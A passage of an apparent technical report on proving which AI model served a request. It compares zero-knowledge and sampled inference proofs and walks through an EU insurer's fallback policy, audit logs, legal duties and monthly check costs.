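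The TOPLOC paper also estimates that zkLLM would take weeks to prove an answer of 2,000 tokens, because it assumes a separate proof for every token. *Sable* (2026), which describes a newer proof system, gives zkLLM's proving time as 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token. At that rate, zkLLM could prove about 2,000 tokens in 803 seconds, so the estimate of weeks seems much too high.

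| System | Model proved | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2 13B | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.48–0.75 | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A 400-billion-parameter model | 0.56 | Yes |

Newer GPUs account for part of the improvement. FlashProve's figure counts only active parameters because its model is a mixture of experts, which uses a fraction of its weights for each token. At FlashProve's rate, proving 1,000 tokens from a model with 20 billion active parameters would take about 11 seconds.

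Anthropic published FlashProve, developed with outside researchers from EPFL, MIT and elsewhere, on 2 November 2026. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) gives substitution by a routing service as one reason for proving inference. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. Song explains that this ratio is relative to the time a fast server takes to read the text. Writing is slower than reading, so the overhead relative to generating an answer should be lower, but it would still be far too high for routine use. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, quotes the phrase "intermediate progress", which seems fair.

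FlashProve and zkLLM also prove a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers. Commercial servers use floating-point numbers, so they may pick a different token. If that happens, an honest provider can't prove the answer it gave. It could serve the whole-number version instead, but then it couldn't use the fast software it normally runs.

### Proving a random sample of the work

A provider can reduce the computation needed by proving only a random sample of the calculation. The lightweight method from March 2026 commits to all of a model's activations in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals those along a sampled path through the network. Checking takes about 12 milliseconds. The proof is about 3.4 megabytes and includes the weights along that path, so the method doesn't suit providers that want to keep their weights secret. Part of its guarantee also relies on the assumption that different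 models produce distinguishable activations, rather than on cryptography.

Song's FlashProve-Next, also from November 2026, samples the work but keeps the weights hidden. It works as follows:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rule for picking tokens.
2. The normal serving software answers the request while a recorder saves the inputs and results of each block of work, such as one matrix multiplication.
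3. The provider commits to this record and the answer.
4. A random selection, weighted by computing cost, then determines which blocks and which token choices it must prove.
5. The proof shows that each selected result is within the rounding error expected from its recorded inputs, without revealing which blocks those were.

The provider commits before it knows the selection, so it can't do only the selected blocks properly. If a share σ of the work is wrong and the proof covers *k* random blocks, the probability of catching at least one bad block is

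1 − (1 − σ)^*k*

If half the work is wrong, ten checks catch the provider 99.9% of the time. FlashProve-Next uses 105, because a provider that derives the selection from a hash can secretly retry with slightly different commitments until the checks miss the wrong work. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of the service. The chance that any of them passes 105 checks is at most 2⁶⁴ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about one in two trillion. Reading the prompt, generating the answer and picking the tokens are each sampled separately, for a total of 315 checks. If the customer supplies a random number after the provider commits, 153 checks are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

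The default thresholds allow just under half of the computation to be wrong, although the formula suggests that the checks would often catch smaller shares. If a tenth of the work were wrong, 105 checks would miss it about once in 64,000 attempts. But a provider could make that many attempts in secret, so the customer has no guarantee below the threshold.

Checking each block separately lets FlashProve-Next work with ordinary floating-point servers, because rounding errors don't build up from one block to the next. But with PyTorch's default settings, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of multiplication on an honest server fell outside the tolerance. Stricter settings fixed this and reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. Later tests of five models on newer GPUs produced no false rejections in 3.8 million blocks and rows. The tolerance is also tight enough to detect 8-bit weights. In a simulation,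 using those weights put blocks that made up 68% of the computation outside the tolerance.

The main measured proof was for Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters. The proof used 153 checks, took 450 seconds of GPU time (570 seconds with preparation), and was 8 MiB in size. Checking the proof of the full answer took 10.8 seconds on an ordinary processor. Song also reports a 10-millisecond check for a small test calculation in the same format.

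In a separate test with only 12 checks, the verifier accepted an honest answer and rejected all 13 attacks, which included 4-bit weights, skipped layers and an altered system prompt. Song excludes some cheats designed around the checks, and estimates that one of them could let a provider skip about 70% of the work of reading a prompt. A provider with a strong financial motive might well try it.

The full process took about 103 times as long as generating the answer. This ratio isn't comparable with FlashProve's, because Song's baseline was a small model serving one request at a time, which leaves much of a GPU idle. Compared with a busy commercial server, the ratio would probably be much higher.

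Song therefore suggests proving at most 1% of answers, chosen after the provider has committed to all of them. Suppose the insurer gets 10,000 answers a month and the provider uses a cheaper model for 5% of them. A random audit of 1% would include at least one of those 500 with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The provider would have to keep its records until the audit, and the insurer would learn of the problem only afterwards.

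*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to billing. The provider's receipt commits to the evidence, and the provider produces a proof only if an auditor asks for one. In a test with eight calls, this reduced the time the protocol took during the requests from 1.2 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The proofs covered only part of the work, so the test doesn't show that delayed proofs would be practical for a large model.

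### Who has to cooperate

All of these methods need some help from the provider, except Token-DiFR at temperature zero.

| Method | What the provider must do | What the verifier must hold | What stays unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | Record its largest activations | Weights, full prompt, answer and trace | How the provider chose the tokens |
| Token-DiFR | Accept a seed and disclose how it picks tokens | Weights, full prompt, answer and seed | Deviations no larger than normal hardware differences |
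| FlashProve | Commit to its weights and prove the answer | Commitment, prompt, answer and proof | Hidden prompts and reasoning |
| FlashProve-Next | Commit to its weights and settings, record its work and prove a sample | Commitment, request, visible answer and proof | Errors below the threshold and some specialised cheats |

Cryptographic proofs have a large advantage for an insurer that uses a gateway, which is that the insurer can detect changes the gateway makes. In FlashProve-Next, the proof covers the request, the answer and a nonce from the customer, so the insurer can check it however many companies relayed them. If the gateway cut pages from a claims file or sent the question to another model, its proof wouldn't match both the insurer's request and the expected commitment.

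Someone the insurer trusts still has to link the commitment to the advertised model, as with a hash of secret weights, because a valid proof about secret weights does not guarantee that a model of the declared size did useful work, as Gong and colleagues conclude.

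## Records, contracts and checks an organisation can use now

No major maker of closed-weight models routinely supplies proof of which model produced an answer. An organisation can still decide in advance which substitute models it will accept, and keep records that separate what it observed itself from what other companies told it.

Suppose the insurer operates in the EU, handles medical claims and asks its AI assistant 10,000 questions a month. It has three routes:

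- Claude Fable 5.2 on Amazon Bedrock, in an EU region
- the same model on Google Cloud, in an EU region
- Llama 3.3 70B on a rented EU server that attests the weights it loaded

A hosted gateway chooses between the two Claude routes. If the gateway returns an error or stops responding, the insurer's own application calls the Llama server directly. Because this call is direct, the application can check the server's attestation itself.

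The insurer buys Claude from cloud companies because of its region rule. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists global and US-only processing for the company's own API, but no EU-only option. The example assumes both clouds offer Fable 5.2 in the EU. The insurer must also settle how long others may keep its data. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable models require 30 days' retention by default for safety monitoring, although eligible customers can arrange zero retention.

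### When to substitute and when to stop

The insurer's policy starts every task on Amazon and sets a separate fallback rule for each.

| Task | Permitted substitutes, in order | Failures that allow a switch | Regions | When to stop instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about published policy wording | Claude on Google, then Llama | Timeout, rate limit, server error | Any | Every route fails |
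| Summarise a claims file for an employee | Claude on Google, then Llama | Timeout, rate limit, server error | EU only | Claude refuses, or no EU route is left |
| Copy claim details into a database | Claude on Google, then Llama | Timeout, rate limit, server error | EU only | The answer fails a format check |
| Recommend a decision on a medical claim | Claude on Google | Timeout, rate limit, server error | EU only | Neither Claude route works |
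| Pay an approved claim | None | None | EU only | Anything fails |

Whether a weaker model should step in depends on the cost of its extra mistakes and the cost of waiting. If the substitute gives a bad answer with probability *e*ₛ and the first choice with probability *e*₁, a bad answer costs *L*, and waiting costs *W*, substitution is cheaper when

(*e*ₛ − *e*₁) × *L* < *W*

Suppose Llama gets 8% of the insurer's questions wrong, Claude gets 4% wrong, and waiting an hour for Claude costs $5. If a bad summary costs $20 of an employee's time, switching to Llama adds an expected cost of 80 cents, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the insurer should switch. If a bad recommendation on a medical claim costs $2,000, switching adds an expected $80, and an employee should decide the claim without the assistant.

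Payments have no fallback because a repeated call could pay a claim twice, so somebody has to check before trying again.

The insurer also sends refused requests to an employee. Google's copy of the model would probably refuse too, and Anthropic charges for refusals in its biology category even if the model produced no output. The insurer could therefore be charged twice for a claims file with a toxicology report and still get no answer. It could retry on an Opus model, but on Bedrock its own software would have to send the retry, and according to AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)*, it would have five minutes to claim the refund on caching costs. The insurer would also have to evaluate Opus, which is hard to justify if refusals are rare.

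### The record of one fallback

The table shows an invented record of a claim summary request that was eventually sent to Llama. "Observed" means the insurer's own software detected the fact. The names in code format come from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for how software records its activity.

| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request ID | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07, `clm-8817` | Observed |
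| Task and policy version | Claim summary, version 14 | Observed |
| Hash of the request | `9b41…` | Observed |
| Requested model (`gen_ai.request.model`) | `claude-fable-5-2` | Observed |
| Attempt 1: endpoint and region | Amazon Bedrock, Frankfurt | Asserted by gateway |
| Attempt 1: result (`error.type`) | `503` after 0.4 seconds | Asserted by gateway |
| Attempt 2: endpoint and region | Google Cloud, Belgium | Asserted by gateway |
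| Attempt 2: result (`error.type`) | `timeout` after 10 seconds | Asserted by gateway |
| Reason for attempt 3 | Gateway returned an error with no routes left | Observed |
| Attempt 3: endpoint (`server.address`) | `llama.example.eu` | Observed |
| Attempt 3: region | Netherlands | Asserted by provider |
| Returned model (`gen_ai.response.model`) | `llama-3.3-70b` | Asserted by provider |
| Hash of the loaded weights | `a91f…` | Attested |
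| Measurement of the server's software | `d204…` | Attested |
| Input and output tokens | 20,000 and 500 | Asserted by provider |
| Hash of the answer | `52be…` | Observed |

The insurer has good evidence that Llama wrote this answer, but only the gateway's report that it tried Claude first. On a normal day, Claude would answer through the gateway, and the evidence of which model answered would be weaker. The returned model name would be an unattested claim from the provider, relayed by the gateway.

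If the insurer ran the gateway software itself, it would see the endpoints and errors directly. With a hosted gateway, it can at least use its own accounts at Amazon and Google, so that they send their bills to the insurer. If the gateway reports 9,700 answers from Claude in a month and the two bills cover only 9,100, the insurer should ask what happened to the other 600. With signed gateway receipts, the insurer could check each request.

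The application has to write this record because no other party sees all of it. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, and the third attempt bypassed the gateway.

The standard fields cover only part of what the insurer needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a provider name, which may differ from the actual provider, and only recommends recording the returned model. The server address should be the one behind any intermediary, if available, but with a hosted gateway the recorded address may be only what the gateway reports. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for OpenAI client operations* also has a field for OpenAI's `system_fingerprint`. The list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has no field for the reason for a fallback, the policy version or a hash of the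 answer, so the insurer has to add its own.

These names may still change. Wang reports that the generative AI conventions moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August, so the insurer should store the conventions' version with each record.

Model names also need translation, because platforms spell the same model's name differently. For example, AI API Radar's *Claude Fable 5* gives OpenRouter's version as `anthropic/claude-fable-5`. Software that checked for an exact match between the requested and returned names would report a substitution even when only the spelling differed.

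The record holds hashes because prompts and answers contain medical details. OpenTelemetry makes storing the full text optional for the same reason. The insurer still needs to keep the text, under tighter access rules, so that it can compare it with the hashes if a customer disputes a claim.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act uses "provider" differently from the rest of this field. Under the Act, providers are those who develop AI systems and deployers are those who use them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). An insurer that builds a system for its own use can be both.

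The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include AI for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. This category includes an assistant that helps set health premiums, but probably not one that summarises claims.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its suppliers about the information and technical access the developer needs.

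These duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the category that includes insurance pricing. The duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot kept its original date of 2 August 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus*.

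None of these duties requires a company to name the model that wrote an answer. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of standards and regulations and found that none covers, from the customer's side, whether a service delivers the model it promised. California's law on frontier AI comes a little closer because, according to Ristea and Mavroudis, it requires developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", but that applies to the system as a whole, not to each answer.

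An insurer with a high-risk system should log which model answered anyway. Article 12 logs are meant to help identify risks and substantial modifications, which is difficult without a record of when the system switched models. Keeping logs for six months is also not enough for an insurer whose customers can dispute a decision years later.

The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already matters more for most EU insurers. It requires their contracts with technology suppliers to state where the suppliers process data. Contracts for critical functions must also give the insurer rights of access and audit.

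### What providers promise

Anthropic promises in *Model deprecations* to give at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It gave 60 days' notice for Claude Opus 4.5, announcing on 23 November 2026 that the model would retire on 22 January 2027. Requests to a retired model fail with a 404 error and are not redirected to a newer model, so the insurer's fallback chain also needs a rule for that error.

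The insurer in this example can't rely on the promise, because it doesn't buy Claude directly from Anthropic. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock, and Google does the same for its Claude service. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model on its own API, but tells cloud customers to check the dates themselves.

Other hosts give less notice. DigitalOcean promises 14 days in its *Model Support Policy*, but it may change that period for Anthropic and OpenAI models to fit those companies' schedules.

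A provider can also end the whole service. ConductAtlas quotes Anthropic's commercial terms as requiring 30 days' notice if the company ends the contract for convenience, but allowing it to stop immediately if it reasonably believes the law prohibits the service. Prices can also change, because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* ties fees to a published price list that the company may update.

Anthropic offers customers audit documents such as SOC 2 Type II reports, for which an outside auditor tests a company's security controls over several months. These reports help with security reviews, but they can't show which model answered on a particular day.

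The insurer should ask the gateway and both cloud companies for four further terms:

- They name the model and version in every reply, and switch only as the insurer's policy allows.
- They give 60 days' notice of retirements, and advance notice of changes to precision, filters or default settings.
- They hand over a record of every attempt when the insurer asks.
- They list every company and region that a request may pass through.

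A small customer may not get all of these. A signed promise gives the insurer a remedy if its logs or tests show a breach, but it doesn't prove which model answered.

### A monthly schedule of checks

The insurer should test every model in the chain on its own work, including the ones that rarely answer. The cost estimate uses these assumptions:

- A question has 20,000 input tokens.
- Claude produces 2,500 output tokens, including private reasoning, and Llama produces 500.
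- Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, Anthropic's current prices.
- The clouds add 10% for keeping data in one region, the premium that Anthropic listed in 2025.
- The Llama server costs $1 per million tokens.

On these assumptions, a question costs 1.1 × ($0.16 + $0.10) = $0.286 on Claude and about $0.02 on Llama. Amazon and Google set their own prices for Claude, so the actual bill may differ.

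| Check | How often | Requests a month | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 300 past questions on all three routes | Monthly | 900 | $178 |
| Rehearse three failures with 100 questions each | Monthly | 300 | $33 |
| Compare both clouds' Claude with Anthropic's own API | Weekly | 3,250 | $44 |
| Probe the Llama server for changes | Hourly | A few thousand | Under $1 |

The total is about $255 a month, or 9% of the $2,860 that 10,000 ordinary questions would cost on Claude. Anthropic's batch service would halve the price of evaluations run on its own API, but those evaluations wouldn't test the routes the insurer's employees use.

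Staff time costs more. If employees paid $30 an hour spend five minutes on each of 60 answers, that adds $150. Half a day of an engineer's time at $80 an hour adds another $320.

In the rehearsals, an engineer blocks Amazon, then both Claude routes, then the gateway. Each time, the answer should arrive before the application times out, the request should stay in its permitted region, and the log should be complete. Sending 100 questions within an hour also tests the backup at roughly the load of a busy period.

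Rehearsals can also reveal requests that work on only one model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from its API in the version dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now fail with a 400 error. An application that set the temperature for Llama and sent the same request to Claude would get that error every time.

The change also limits which probes work on Claude. Earlier API versions reject any non-default temperature on recent Claude models, so the insurer can't use methods that need a temperature at or near zero, but it can still compare ordinary text. The weekly check sends each of 25 short questions ten times to Amazon, to Google and to Anthropic's own API, which is the trusted reference. The estimate allows 100 input and 300 output tokens per request. The questions contain no personal data, so the region rule doesn't apply to them.

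As with any output test, a pass can't rule out a substitute model that answers only a few requests, and a failure is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove fraud.

The insurer should repeat the full evaluation whenever a provider announces a change. With 60 days' notice, at least one monthly evaluation falls before the retirement date. A host that gives 14 days' notice could announce a model's retirement and withdraw the model between two evaluations.

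### The case for one direct provider

Much of this work is needed only because the insurer uses several routes. If its application called Claude on Amazon directly, one fewer company would read its medical files. The connection would show whose server answered, and the log would no longer depend on a gateway's record of failed attempts. The insurer would have one model to evaluate and one contract to negotiate.

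The gain in availability may be smaller than it sounds. By the earlier outage figures, a single provider is down 0.5% of the time, and two providers behind a gateway are down about 0.15%. Over 2,000 working hours a year, that is ten hours of downtime with one provider and about three with two. An insurer that uses the assistant only for summaries could reasonably accept the seven extra hours of delay. For a hospital or an emergency line, avoiding those hours would probably justify involving the extra companies.

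Using a single provider leaves the insurer more exposed to long interruptions. But when Fable 5 was withdrawn in June 2026, a customer with only one provider could still have switched by hand to another Claude model it had already tested.

The insurer could also keep both clouds and drop the hosted gateway. Its own application, or gateway software on its own servers, could call Amazon first and Google second. The insurer would have to maintain and patch that software, but no additional company would see the requests or control the record of where they went.

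The best starting point for this insurer seems to be one direct cloud route, with Llama tested and ready for an employee to switch on. The insurer can add automatic fallback later for tasks where its records show that waiting does more harm than a weaker answer.
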